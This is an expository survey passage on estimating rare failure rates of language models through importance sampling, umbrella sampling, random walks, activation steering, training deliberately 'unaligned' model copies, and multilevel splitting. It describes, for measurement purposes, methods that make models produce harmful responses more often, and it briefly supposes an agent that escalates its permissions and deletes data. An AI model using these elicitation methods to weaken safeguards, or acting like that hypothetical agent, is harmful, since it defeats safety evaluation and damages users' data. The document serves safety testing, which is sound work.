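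Suppose it supplies N_k of the N samples, a share of α_k = N_k/N. Shirts (2017), in *Reweighting from the mixture distribution as a better way*, explains the method as putting all the samples into one pot. The pot is a sample from the mixture of the windows, so the importance weight is the target probability divided by the mixture probability:

w(x) = p(x) / Σ α_k q_k(x) = 1 / Σ [α_k exp(b_k φ(x)) / Z_k].

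The target probability p(x) cancels, leaving only the score, the shares and the constants. It makes no difference which window a sample came from. (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* prints the share as 1/N_k, apparently a misprint, since the shares have to add up to one.)

If one window is the unmodified target distribution, with share α₀, no weight can exceed 1/α₀, as in Kim and colleagues' method.

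The constants Z_k are still unknown. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, which Shirts and Chodera (2008), in *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states*, introduced, estimates them from the same samples. Each constant is the average of exp(b_j φ) over the target distribution, and the weights convert averages over the pot into averages over the target. So

Z_j = (1/N) Σ w(xₙ) exp(b_j φ(xₙ)), summing over all N samples.

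Every weight on the right depends on all the constants, so the equations are circular. A program starts from a guess, uses it to calculate new constants, and repeats until the constants stop changing. Shirts and Chodera note that this works from any starting guess. The equations determine only the ratios between the constants, but the target distribution needs no correction, so its constant is 1. The estimated failure rate is then the total weight of the failures divided by N.

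For large samples, this method has the lowest variance of any known way to combine such data. Shirts and Chodera used it to estimate how far a DNA hairpin, a strand folded back on itself, stretched under a given force, using laboratory measurements taken at 16 different forces, including that one. For lengths that were rare at that force, pooling all 16 experiments made the error bars more than ten times smaller. Collecting 16 times as much data at that force alone would have made them only about four times smaller.

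### A two-window example

Suppose a judge gives each response a score of 0 (ordinary), 1 (borderline) or 2 (a failure). Unknown to the tester, 90% of responses in the target distribution are ordinary, 10% are borderline and one in a million is a failure.

The first window is ordinary sampling. The second multiplies the probability of a response by 100,000 for each point of its score, so a borderline response gets a factor of 10⁵ and a failure gets 10¹⁰. Borderline responses and failures then each make up about half of the second window. With 1,000 responses from each window, typical counts are:

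| Score | Ordinary window | Biased window | Total | Weight of each response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 2 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | 600 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.000004 |

The weights depend on the biased window's constant, Z. Each window supplied half the responses, so a borderline response has a weight of 1/(0.5 + 0.5 × 10⁵/Z). The right Z makes the weights of all 2,000 responses add up to 2,000. A guess of 10,000 gives a total of about 1,909, and a guess of 40,000 gives about 2,143. The solution is very close to 20,000, which gives the weights in the table. The failures have a total weight of 500 × 0.000004 = 0.002, and dividing by 2,000 gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million.

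The ordinary window contains no failures, but 10% of its responses are borderline. The biased window contains equal numbers of borderline responses and failures. Since the bias made each failure 100,000 times more likely relative to a borderline response, failures must be 100,000 times rarer than borderline responses under ordinary sampling. The estimated failure rate is therefore a tenth of one in 100,000, or one in a million. The relative standard error is about 11%, and ordinary sampling would need about 77 million tests to match it.

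About 95% of the time, the biased window contains no ordinary responses. Self-normalised weights from that window alone then give a failure rate of one in 100,000, which is ten times too high.

### A missing link

The example depends on the borderline responses because only they appear in both windows. Suppose they were too rare to appear in the ordinary window, and the tester made the bias strong enough to fill the second window with borderline responses and failures. The tester can still estimate from the second window how rare failures are compared with borderline responses. But the same counts would be likely whether borderline responses were one in 10,000 or one in a million, and the failure rate would differ by a factor of 100 between those two cases.

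Without enough overlap between windows, the equations usually still have a solution, so the program returns a number, but that number depends more on the tester's choice of bias than on the data. In a longer series of windows, a single gap in the overlap makes every probability beyond it wrong by the same factor. The comparisons among the windows beyond the gap can all be correct, so the curve looks smooth on both sides.

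Chemists check for gaps between windows with an overlap matrix. Each entry is the average probability, calculated from content alone, that samples from one window came from another. In the two-window example, the entry for samples from the biased window is 0.083, because half of them are borderline and a borderline response has a one-in-six chance of coming from the ordinary window. A common rule is that the entry for neighbouring windows should be at least 0.03. *Accelerated Computation of Free Energy Profile at ab Initio Quantum Mechanical/Molecular Mechanics* (2018) applies this rule to molecular simulations, and Dorman and colleagues apply it to text.

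The overlap check tests only whether the windows connect. If two kinds of failure have the same high score and the random walks find only one of them, the estimate will be too low even if the windows overlap perfectly.

### Rare stories from a small model

Dorman and colleagues studied TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Every story began with the same prompt, "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc", and the model added 100 tokens. Because the model is small, they could generate millions of stories on a limited budget.

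They used two scores. One was the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to its own continuation. The other was the automated readability index, which estimates the age a reader needs to be from the length of words and sentences:

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

A score of 1 corresponds to a child of five or six and a score of 14 to a university student. Very difficult text is unwanted from a model built for children, so it served as a harmless stand-in for a safety failure. The score was capped at 15, partly because a few extreme stories otherwise stopped the random walks.

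Their random walk, called transition path sampling, also comes from chemistry. At each step it cuts the current story at a random point, keeps the beginning and has the model write a new ending. The walk accepts the new story if it scores higher in the direction of the bias. If the score drops by d, the walk accepts the new story with probability exp(−bd), where b is the bias strength, and otherwise keeps the old one.

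The slides for *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* give an example with the prompt "The sky is" and a bias towards difficult text. The current text, "The sky is blue and cloudy. What day is it?", has a readability score of −3.86. Replacing the ending gives "The sky is blue, radiant and dazzling", which scores 2.26, so the walk accepts it. The next proposal replaces "dazzling" with "cloudy" and scores 0.91. Its acceptance probability is 0.87, which corresponds to a bias strength of about 0.1. The random draw is 0.94, so the walk rejects the change.

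Because the model itself generates each new ending, its probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule, and the tester needs only the text and its score. An outside researcher could run the method on a commercial model through its ordinary interface, without access to its weights or token probabilities, as long as the interface supports continuing a partly written response.

For each score, Dorman and colleagues used ten bias strengths towards high values and ten towards low ones. Each walk took 40,000 steps at one strength before moving to the next, so it started at each new strength from a story typical of the previous one. Parallel walks brought the total to 400,000 stories per strength. The researchers discarded the first tenth of each walk's steps at each strength. They then compared the parallel walks using the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which is close to 1 when separate walks have similar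 averages relative to their internal spread, and dropped the data from every strength where the statistic reached 1.1.

About seven million of the eight million stories remained, including 200,000 from ordinary sampling. With that share of ordinary stories, no weight could exceed about 35. A new ending averaged 50 tokens, so the procedure generated about 4 × 10⁸ tokens for each score. For comparison, the researchers generated 4.2 million ordinary stories with the same number of tokens.

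### How far into the tail it reached

Ordinary sampling found few or no stories in the tails, and the readability of its stories stayed within the range of the training data. The ladder went well beyond that range. The slides report probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ and describe this as a 10⁸-fold improvement over ordinary sampling, based on about a million samples. With 4.2 million stories, ordinary sampling could not detect anything much rarer than one in four million, so the improvement over that sample is closer to 20 million-fold.

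The stories rated most difficult were nonsense. One began with a friend named "Trurururu" and went on repeating "ru" more than 50 times. The readability formula counts characters per word, so a single very long word is enough to produce an extreme score. The model also gave many of these texts a high probability, because repetition is easy to predict once it has started. Dorman and colleagues suggest that a filter could detect repeated tokens, which take little computation to count while the model is still writing. The search favors any text that scores high, so a tester who wanted to know how often the model writes like a university textbook would have measured the rate of a different failure, repetitive nonsense.

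### What the error analysis warns about

Shirts and Chodera caution that their uncertainty formula can severely understate the uncertainty when samples are correlated, as successive steps of a random walk are. Dorman and colleagues instead used a bootstrap. They resampled whole walks with replacement 100 times, repeated the full calculation each time, and took 96% confidence intervals from the spread of the results. In the tails, these intervals were much narrower relative to the estimates than those from ordinary sampling.

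But the bootstrap can measure only how much the walks differ from one another. The reported sample sizes imply about ten walks in each direction, which is few for this purpose. If all ten miss the same kind of story, the interval will not reflect the omission.

The researchers also compared their final estimates with those from only the first half of each walk. Most estimates changed little, but some in the tails changed by nearly their own size. The researchers conclude that the tail estimates are likely to have the right order of magnitude but could change substantially with longer walks. The changes ranged from somewhat smaller than the half-width of the confidence intervals to about equal to it, so the error from walks that had not settled was comparable to the random error. Running more walks would reduce only the random error, so they recommend longer walks.

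Walks with a strong bias often got stuck because, once they reached an extreme story, nearly every new ending lowered the score, so almost all were rejected. Discarding the windows where this happens is sensible at the far end of the series, where it only shortens the range of scores covered, but discarding one in the middle can remove the overlap that connects the windows beyond it to the rest.

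The cutting move also rarely changes the start of the text. Changing the first few tokens requires a cut near the beginning, and such cuts are uncommon. When one happens, the model rewrites almost the whole story and usually produces an ordinary one, which the walk rejects. The stories from one walk therefore tend to share an opening. This could matter more for a chat model, whose first few words often determine whether it refuses a request.

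Dorman and colleagues propose several remedies. A model that can fill in missing text could rewrite the middle of a story while keeping its ending. Walks at different bias strengths could also swap stories occasionally, which would free a stuck walk.

They repeated the readability experiment with four other prompts, using half as many steps per strength. The ladder nearly always reached further than ordinary sampling, but for one prompt it did worse in the tail of very easy text. They suggest that this prompt needed different bias strengths. Choosing the strengths by hand for thousands of prompts would be impractical. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that methods that need a biased distribution usually require a separate procedure to find a good one.

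The number of tokens required is a further obstacle. Dorman and colleagues point out that their histograms took about 10⁹ tokens, while Google reported processing about 10¹⁵ tokens a month. A single prompt therefore took about a millionth of Google's monthly traffic, and a thousand prompts would take about a thousandth.

### Failures that are simply yes or no

Readability varies by degrees, but most safety failures are yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a response contains working instructions for a weapon. Dorman and colleagues warn that biasing directly towards such a judgement does not work, because a random walk moves into the tail by accepting many small improvements, and a score of 0 or 1 has no intermediate values. If the model writes a failure once in a million attempts, a walk that uses the model's own endings will take about a million steps to reach its first failure, however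 strong the bias.

The tester therefore needs a second score that changes gradually and tends to rise as a response gets closer to failure. Dorman and colleagues suggest counting words associated with unsafe text or using a reward model, which is trained to grade responses. This score only guides the sampling. The judge still decides which sampled responses are failures, and the weights correct for the score's bias, so a crude score does not by itself make the estimate wrong.

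A poorly chosen score can make the estimate very imprecise, though. For example, a count of alarming words would steer the walk towards lurid stories and away from calm, accurate instructions. If most real failures are of the calm kind, the biased windows will contain few of them, and the estimate will usually be too low. If a failure is so abrupt that no score rises gradually towards it, the intermediate windows won't help the walk reach it.

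### An umbrella over prompts

The Nottingham method holds the prompt fixed and biases the response. To estimate a failure rate over all of a service's traffic, the windows would have to extend from ordinary prompts to the ones most likely to cause failures.

A tester could build such a ladder by treating the prompt and response as a single text. This would require a language model that writes prompts like those of real users. If the cut fell in the response, the tested model would write a new ending as before. If it fell in the prompt, the prompt-writing model would finish the prompt and the tested model would answer it. The probabilities under both models would again cancel, apart from a simple correction when the length of the text changed.

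The rate would apply to the prompts that the first model writes, so it would be only as realistic as those prompts. The ladder would also need a score that rises gradually across different subjects, from a recipe to a request for a poison, and enough overlap between its biased distributions to connect those subjects. Changing a prompt would mean discarding the old response, so walks would probably get stuck more easily than they did with the children's stories.

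Dorman and colleagues leave varied prompts to future work. They suggest measuring a few prompts accurately and extrapolating to the rest, or training one biased model to serve many prompts. Wu and Hilton's random walk biases the prompts, but it uses a single tilt, and its prompts are strings of unrelated tokens. Kim and colleagues come closest to umbrella sampling over prompts, because they combine ordinary and biased samples of school mathematics problems, which amounts to using two windows. Their templates give the exact probability of every problem, so they don't have to estimate unknown normalizing constants to link the windows. Neither group used a longer series of windows over prompts in ordinary language.

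## Sampling from an altered, less safe version of the model

Some researchers alter the language model so that it misbehaves more often, then sample from the altered version. The Nottingham physicists instead leave the model unchanged and bias which of its responses a random walk accepts. Sampling from an altered model produces independent responses, so there is no random walk that can get stuck. The tester can also calculate exactly how likely the original and altered models were to write each response, so there are no unknown constants to estimate.

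An altered copy has an advantage over other sources of bad responses because it keeps most of the original model's grammar, knowledge and style. Failing responses are still mostly ordinary writing, so the copy tends to fail in words the original might have used. A different model might write equally harmful text that the original would almost never produce, and that text's importance weight would be close to zero.

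Yang and colleagues also give a practical reason for altering the model. A language model generates each token based on everything before it, so biasing its responses requires coordinated adjustments to an enormous number of next-token distributions. A single change to the model adjusts them all together.

### How small differences compound

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the importance weight is a product of ratios, one per token:

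w(y) = Π p(yₜ | earlier tokens) / q(yₜ | earlier tokens).

Suppose the original model begins a harmful answer with probability 1 in 1,000, the altered version does so half the time, and both assign the same probabilities to all later tokens. Every harmful answer then has the same weight, 0.002, which is ideal. In practice, the later probabilities also differ slightly, and these differences multiply across tokens. If the alteration makes every token of one harmful answer 5% more likely and leaves the token probabilities of another unchanged, after 200 tokens the first answer's probability has risen by a factor of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, relative to the second's. The sample will contain many answers like the first, but any answer like the second will have a weight about 17,000 times as large.

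More often, some ratios are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) measures this in reinforcement learning, where a training program reweights text written by a slightly different version of the model. The logarithm of the whole-response ratio was roughly normally distributed, and its standard deviation grew as the square root of the response's length.

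If the log ratio of a single token has standard deviation σ, the log weight of a response with L tokens has variance Lσ². With normally distributed log weights, the effective number of failures is the actual number multiplied by exp(−Lσ²). For responses of 200 tokens, this gives:

| Typical difference per token | Effective share of the failures found | Failures needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
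| 5% | 61% | about 165 |
| 10% | 14% | about 740 |
| 20% | 0.03% | about 300,000 |

If the weights were equal, 100 failures would be enough. Doubling the difference per token from 10% to 20% multiplies the number of failures needed by about 400, so this kind of method has to keep the altered model very close to the original on nearly every token.

### Shifting the model's activations

When Angell and colleagues sampled repeatedly, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, and from 16.6% to 99.5% for the small Llama-3.2-1B. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first because it answered fewer of the requests harmfully, but it looked less safe after about 1,000 samples per request.

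That experiment took more than three million responses per model. To estimate rates from fewer responses, Angell and colleagues use activation steering. A model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can find a direction associated with a behaviour by comparing the average activations on examples that show the behaviour with those on examples that don't. Shifting the activations along this direction while the model writes makes the behaviour more or less common, without any training. A larger shift produces more failures, but it also moves the model's word choices further from the original's and makes the weights more uneven.

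One way Angell and colleagues keep the altered version close to the original is to have the altered version write the first part of a response and the original write the rest. Every token after the switch has a ratio of 1, so the product of the ratios stops growing. If the versions differ by 20% per token but the switch comes after 20 tokens, the effective share of the failures rises from 0.03% to 45%. This method suits chat models, whose first few words often determine whether they refuse.

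The other device blends the two versions at every token, drawing from

α · (original's probabilities) + (1 − α) · (altered version's probabilities).

The blend gives a positive probability to every token that the original could write, and it limits each token's ratio to 1/α, which is 2 for an equal blend. But a sample's weight is the product of its token ratios, so over 200 tokens it can reach 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. This guarantee is much weaker than the fixed limit that Kim and colleagues got by mixing whole samples.

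### Choosing the settings

The tester has to choose the strength of the shift, the blend and the switching point. Angell and colleagues adapt the cross-entropy method, which O'Kelly and colleagues used to search for dangerous traffic. They generate responses under randomly chosen settings, have the judge identify the failures, and give each failure its importance weight. Then, for every combination of settings φ on a grid, they calculate

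score(φ) = Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) log q_φ(xᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A combination scores well if it would have made the observed failures probable, with the most attention to those that the original model is most likely to produce. The highest score identifies the combination closest to the ideal biased distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The tester can score a new combination on the stored responses without generating more.

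This criterion is related to the variance of the estimate but differs from it because it takes the logarithm of each probability, which reduces the effect of the very large weights that distort an estimate most. Still, in tests with 500 samples per request, the settings chosen with it gave a smaller error on every model than any fixed shift strength the researchers tried.

They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests, then applied them to all 313. This reduces the work of tuning, but a request that leads to an unusual kind of failure may need different settings.

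### How many samples steering saves

With 1,000 samples per request from the altered version, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues say the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and report estimating rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no failures 95% of the time. The 10,000 ordinary samples used for comparison would contain only one failure on average, which limits how closely anyone can check the estimate.

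The researchers also tested harmless requests that might lead a model into sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination (inventing facts). One asked about the mating habits of the "Pacific tree octopus", an animal that does not exist. For each trait they used 20 requests and two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A larger model scored every response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and responses that scored at least 50 on both counted as failures. The coherence threshold excluded the kind of nonsense that filled the extreme end of the children's-story experiment. Reweighting was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these requests.

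Liu and colleagues, who propose a rival method, found steering much less effective. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with three categories of harmful request, using 1,024 samples per run. Averaged over five runs, the estimates were 31% too low, 44% too low and 129% too high. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tests would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. The altered model failed on 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of its samples, compared with 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25% for the original, so in this test the alteration barely made the model less safe. Failures this common hardly need reweighting, and Liu and colleagues may not have tuned the method as well as its inventors did.

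Liu and colleagues' test on a rarer failure is more informative. A small story-writing model produced a toxic continuation of one prompt about 12 times in a million, and the altered version did so on 45% of its draws. Estimates from the altered version still varied between runs by three times the true rate. With the same 14,336 tests, estimates from ordinary sampling would have varied slightly less, by about 2.4 times the true rate. They would have been zero in 84% of runs, however, compared with 11% for the altered version. The altered version made the failure about 36,000 times as common, but the weights were so uneven that the variance did not fall.

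A version tuned to one definition of failure can also give inaccurate estimates for a broader one. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, so that milder stories counted too, and the error of the steered estimate rose from 3% to 58%. The altered version had concentrated on the most toxic stories and produced too few of the milder ones.

### Training the altered version

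Steering gives the tester only a few settings to adjust. Yang and colleagues instead train the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using a method they call Iterative Unalignment. In practice they train a small add-on to the parameters, which takes less computation than changing all of them and worked about as well in early tests.

In each round, the current altered version writes 128 responses. The training program then adjusts the parameters to increase the average over those responses of

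S(y) − λR(y).

S is a stand-in for the failure, R is a penalty for differing from the original model, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. After 300 rounds, the researchers freeze the altered version, draw fresh responses and reweight them as usual. The final importance weights are exact, so a poor choice of S or R makes the estimate noisier but not wrong on average.

Training needs a stand-in for failure because a yes-or-no outcome that almost never happens provides too little signal to learn from. The Nottingham random walk needs a gradual score for the same reason. The stand-in has to vary smoothly with the parameters and give useful values before any failure has occurred. In Yang and colleagues' main tests, a response counts as a "failure" if it contains a particular token. The stand-in is the log probability that the altered version gives that token at each position, averaged over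 all positions, whether or not it writes the token.

### Why the stand-in may be too broad but not too narrow

A good stand-in gives high values to every important kind of failure, but it can also give high values to responses that do not fail. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that obtains elevated permissions and then issues a command that deletes data. It might be hard to write a smooth formula for the whole sequence, but every such failure includes the delete command, so the stand-in could give high values to that command alone. The altered version would then produce many delete commands that are blocked for lack of permission. The judge marks these as harmless, so they waste samples but add nothing to the estimate. If nine out of ten responses are harmless attempts, the tester needs roughly ten times as many samples.

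A stand-in that is too narrow does more damage. Suppose it misses a kind of failure that makes up 30% of the true rate. Training shifts probability towards the other kinds, the sample stops containing the missed kind, and most estimates come out about 30% too low. The penalty cannot solve this, because it only limits how far the altered version strays from the original and does not direct it towards the missed failures.

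In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues trained an altered version of the model to write the word "connect" and used it to estimate the rates of five events. The error was lowest when the event was only that "connect" appeared. It was higher when other words also counted as the event, and when the event required other words in addition to "connect".

### Keeping the weights even

The variance formula gives a reason to penalise the chi-square divergence between the altered version's failures and the ideal mix, but a batch of the altered version's responses usually underestimates this divergence. The largest contributions to it come from failures that the altered version rarely writes, so the batch usually misses them.

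Yang and colleagues use a reversed Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends mostly on what the altered version does write. At each position in a response, it compares the two versions' probabilities for every token u in the vocabulary:

R(y) = Σ over positions, Σ over u: q(u) · log[q(u)/p(u)].

The penalty grows when the altered version puts far more probability on a token than the original does, which helps keep training from settling on a few easy failures. It applies to every response. When the researchers applied it only to failures, nothing restrained the early rounds, and the estimates got worse.

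The right value of λ varies between events and changes during training. If λ is too small, the altered version keeps giving the same few responses, and if it is too large, failures stay rare. The program therefore adjusts λ after every batch, using the effective sample size. Once at least a tenth of the responses are failures, the target is an effective number of failures equal to a tenth of the actual number. If the weights are so uneven that the effective number falls below this target, the program raises λ to strengthen the penalty.

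Before that point, the program uses the effective sample size of the whole batch, with a target of 0.5% of the batch size. The effective size of a batch of 128 responses is always at least 1, or 0.8%, which is above the target, so the penalty only gets weaker at this stage. Throughout training, the feedback can only reflect failures that the altered version has already written.

### Results down to one in a billion

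Yang and colleagues tested 319 harmless events with rates as low as one in a billion. They used GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. In 246 of the tests, the event was a particular token appearing in a response. In another 63, a simple classifier had to score the text above some threshold for profanity. The other ten required three particular words, either in a set order or in any order. Yang and colleagues chose most of the events because their true rates can be calculated accurately by other means.

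The main measure is the number of samples a method needs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate. The table gives results for GPT-2 Small. Its last column compares total computing time, including training, and a value below 1 means ordinary sampling took less time.

| Event | True rate | Ordinary samples | Samples from altered version | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
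| One token, 10-token responses | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750× |
| One token, 30-token responses | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 77 million | 255 | 1,660× |
| One token, 50-token responses | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949× |
| Three words in order, rarest | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35× |
| Three words in any order, rarest | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11× |
| Three words in any order, commonest | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 455 | 256 | 0.007× |

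Yang and colleagues' headline figure, a more than 800-fold reduction in computation, refers to the single-token events in the first three rows. It includes the computation used for training, and it held at every level of accuracy they plotted, the strictest being within a factor of about three. For 50-token responses, the method took about 37 minutes of computing time per event to reach accuracy within a factor of ten, while ordinary sampling would have taken more than 24 days.

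The saving was much smaller for combinations of words. "Any order" was the hardest case because the altered version has to cover every ordering. For six of the ten three-word events, training took more time than it saved. Even for a single token, training took as long as generating about 46,000 ordinary responses. Ordinary sampling reaches the factor-of-ten standard after about 3/μ tests, where μ is the failure rate, so at that standard training saves time only for failures rarer than about one in 15,000.

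The method also needed more samples on the larger model, Gemma-2. For single tokens with rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 10-token responses, it needed 1,445 samples on average, about four times as many as on GPT-2 Small. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's vocabulary, which is five times as large, may be partly responsible.

Training the parameters worked better than training a shift in the activations or a fixed adjustment to the output scores, especially when the researchers required more accuracy. This is some evidence that steering with only a few settings is too imprecise for very rare failures. However, they did not test Angell and colleagues' method itself, which derives its steering direction from examples.

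The researchers tested the Nottingham group's random walk on five single-token events. It estimated the rate of the most common event, about 6 in 10,000, to within 3%, but it found no instances of the three rarest, which all had rates below two in a million. The trained version came within 36% of the true rate on all five events and used slightly less computing time. The test may be unfair to the random walk, because the researchers used the same mild bias strengths for every event. For an event with a rate of 11 in a million, the token was only about six times as common in the biased sample as in ordinary text.

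### Examples of the failure, or a formula for it

Yang and colleagues object that steering needs examples of the failure, both to find the direction and to choose the settings, and that finding examples of a very rare failure is the problem the tester started with. This objection is weaker for familiar kinds of misbehaviour, because the examples do not have to come from the model's ordinary responses to the request under test. Angell and colleagues, for instance, got examples of sycophancy by telling the model to be sycophantic. Once they have a direction, the steered versions produce the failures needed to choose the settings. The objection is stronger when nobody has seen the failure and the tester cannot produce it on request, as might be true of an agent that takes a destructive action only after an unusual series of steps.

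Yang and colleagues' method needs no examples, but it needs a good stand-in, which was easy to find in their experiments. If the failure is the appearance of a certain token, the model's own probability for that token is an almost perfect guide. There is no comparable formula for whether a response gives working instructions for a weapon or subtly misleads a user. A tester could look for a necessary condition, as in the example of the delete command, but would have to be sure that every important kind of failure meets it, which is hard to know for failures nobody has seen.

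Both methods need access to the model's parameters, so most outside researchers cannot use them on a closed commercial model, though its developer can. The Nottingham method needs only the text and a score. Angell and colleagues suggest that future work might build a biased version of a model when researchers can only write the start of a response and see the model's token probabilities.

Longer responses may be a bigger obstacle. Angell and colleagues did not test models that reason before answering, but they explain that the weight for such models would have to include every token of the reasoning, even if the judge read only the final answer. In a conversation, it would include everything the model wrote in every turn, while the probabilities of a simulated user's messages would cancel. Yang and colleagues' longest responses were 50 tokens, but an agent may write tens of thousands. Over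 20,000 tokens, a 2% difference per token makes the weights as uneven as a 20% difference per token does over 200 tokens. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the same problem in training agents, where the ratios for long records of an agent's work can span several orders of magnitude and a few samples can dominate the average.

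## Reaching rare failures in stages by splitting

In splitting, the original model writes every response, which avoids the uneven importance weights that come from sampling an altered model. The tester pauses the model partway through a batch of responses, copies the ones that seem to be heading towards a failure, drops some of the others, and lets the model continue. Each copy takes a share of the probability of the response it came from, so the extra copies don't inflate the estimated failure rate. Testers can also split inputs by copying the ones that bring a model closest to failing and then varying the copies.

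### One in a million as six steps of one in ten

Suppose a judge scores responses for harm, and a score above 60 counts as a failure. One response in ten scores above 10, one in ten of those scores above 20, and so on up to 60. The failure rate is the product of the six steps:

P(above 60) = P(above 10) × P(above 20, given above 10) × … × P(above 60, given above 50) = (1/10)⁶ = 10⁻⁶.

Each factor is large enough to measure directly. The tester draws 1,000 responses and counts how many score above 10. About a hundred do, and the tester uses them as starting points for 1,000 new responses, all of which score above 10. The tester then counts how many of the new responses score above 20. After six rounds, the tester multiplies the six fractions.

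If the responses within each step were independent, 1,000 per step would give each factor a relative standard error of about 9.5%, and the six errors would combine to about 23%. This would take 6,000 responses in total, while ordinary sampling would need about 18 million for the same error. The table shows how many responses a 10% error would require with steps of different sizes.

| Size of each step | Steps | Responses per step | Total responses |
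|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 6 | 5,400 | 32,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (ordinary sampling) | 1 | 100 million | 100 million |

The exact probability of each step matters little as long as none is very low. The number of responses needed also rises slowly as failures become rarer. Estimating a rate of one in a billion takes nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten, and about 73,000 responses in total, compared with a hundred billion for ordinary sampling.

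Real savings are smaller because copies of the same response resemble one another, so 1,000 responses descended from a hundred survivors provide less information than 1,000 independent ones. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) credits Glasserman and colleagues (1999) with showing how the number of copies affects both the variance and the computing cost, and with the advice to keep the population steady. If one response in ten survives each step, each survivor should get ten copies. Twenty copies would double the population at each step, making it 32 times as large after five rounds of copying, while five copies would halve it each time, shrinking 1,000 responses to about 31 over the same five rounds.

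The tester rarely knows in advance which scores one response in ten will exceed. Adaptive splitting sets each threshold from the samples, for example at the score that the top tenth of them reach. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, proved that for large samples this is as precise as using the best fixed thresholds, and it takes little extra computation. Engineers call the same method subset simulation.

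### Splitting inputs

If a model always gives the same output for a given input, the tester has to move each copy of an input to a slightly different one to get new results. The tester does this with a random walk that rejects any move below the current threshold.

This is fairly easy with images, because a program can change every pixel by a tiny amount. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2019), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues used splitting this way to estimate how often random disturbances to an image would make a classifier mislabel it. Parulekar and Liu explain that the method does not transfer directly to text because text is discrete. There is no small step from one word to another, and replacing a single token can change the model's output completely.

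Parulekar and Liu therefore run the random walk inside the model. They return to Wu and Hilton's task of estimating how often a random string makes a small model's top prediction a particular target token. Just before predicting, the model reduces the string to a list of 512 numbers, its final activation. They score an activation by the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The target is the top prediction when this margin is above zero, so a search can approach that event gradually by raising the margin.

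Their algorithm, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting, works as follows:

1. Run the model on random strings, record the activations, and rescale them so that a few very large components do not dominate. Fit a heavy-tailed probability distribution to the results.
2. Take a population of activations, set a threshold based on their scores, discard the activations below it, and replace them with copies of the survivors.
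3. Move each copy in small random steps, with a slight pull towards typical activations. Reject any step that falls below the threshold, and accept or reject the others by a rule that keeps the population in line with the fitted distribution.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches zero. The estimated rate is the product of the fractions that passed each threshold.

In tuning experiments, using a normal distribution instead of the heavy-tailed one typically gave about five times the loss. A random walk without the pull gave about twice the loss, even though it took twice as many steps.

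Unlike Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods, the splitting algorithm doesn't need the exact probability of each input string, and it returned an estimate of zero less often. Its strongest competitor was Quadratic Logit Decomposition, one of Wu and Hilton's methods for extrapolating from activations. That method divides each recorded activation into two parts and recombines the parts in every possible pairing, as if they were independent.

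The best method depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates relative to overestimates. When the two counted about equally, splitting beat all the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the decomposition did best because it tends to overestimate. The splitting estimates were less biased on average, but their errors varied more from one target token to another.

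Another drawback compared with importance sampling is that the algorithm's estimate describes activations drawn from the fitted distribution, and some of the extreme ones may not correspond to any string of tokens. Parulekar and Liu traced several severe underestimates, most visibly on hexadecimal strings, to a poor fit in the tails. Running the random walk for longer would not correct that error. They recommend checking the estimates against real inputs.

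Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, found a way to take small steps and still test real prompts. Their program draws a short list of random numbers from a normal distribution. A fixed formula turns the list into a series of points in the space where a separate, open model represents its tokens. The program picks the token nearest to each point and sends the resulting text to the model under test. The random walk takes small steps in the numbers, even though the text changes in jumps.

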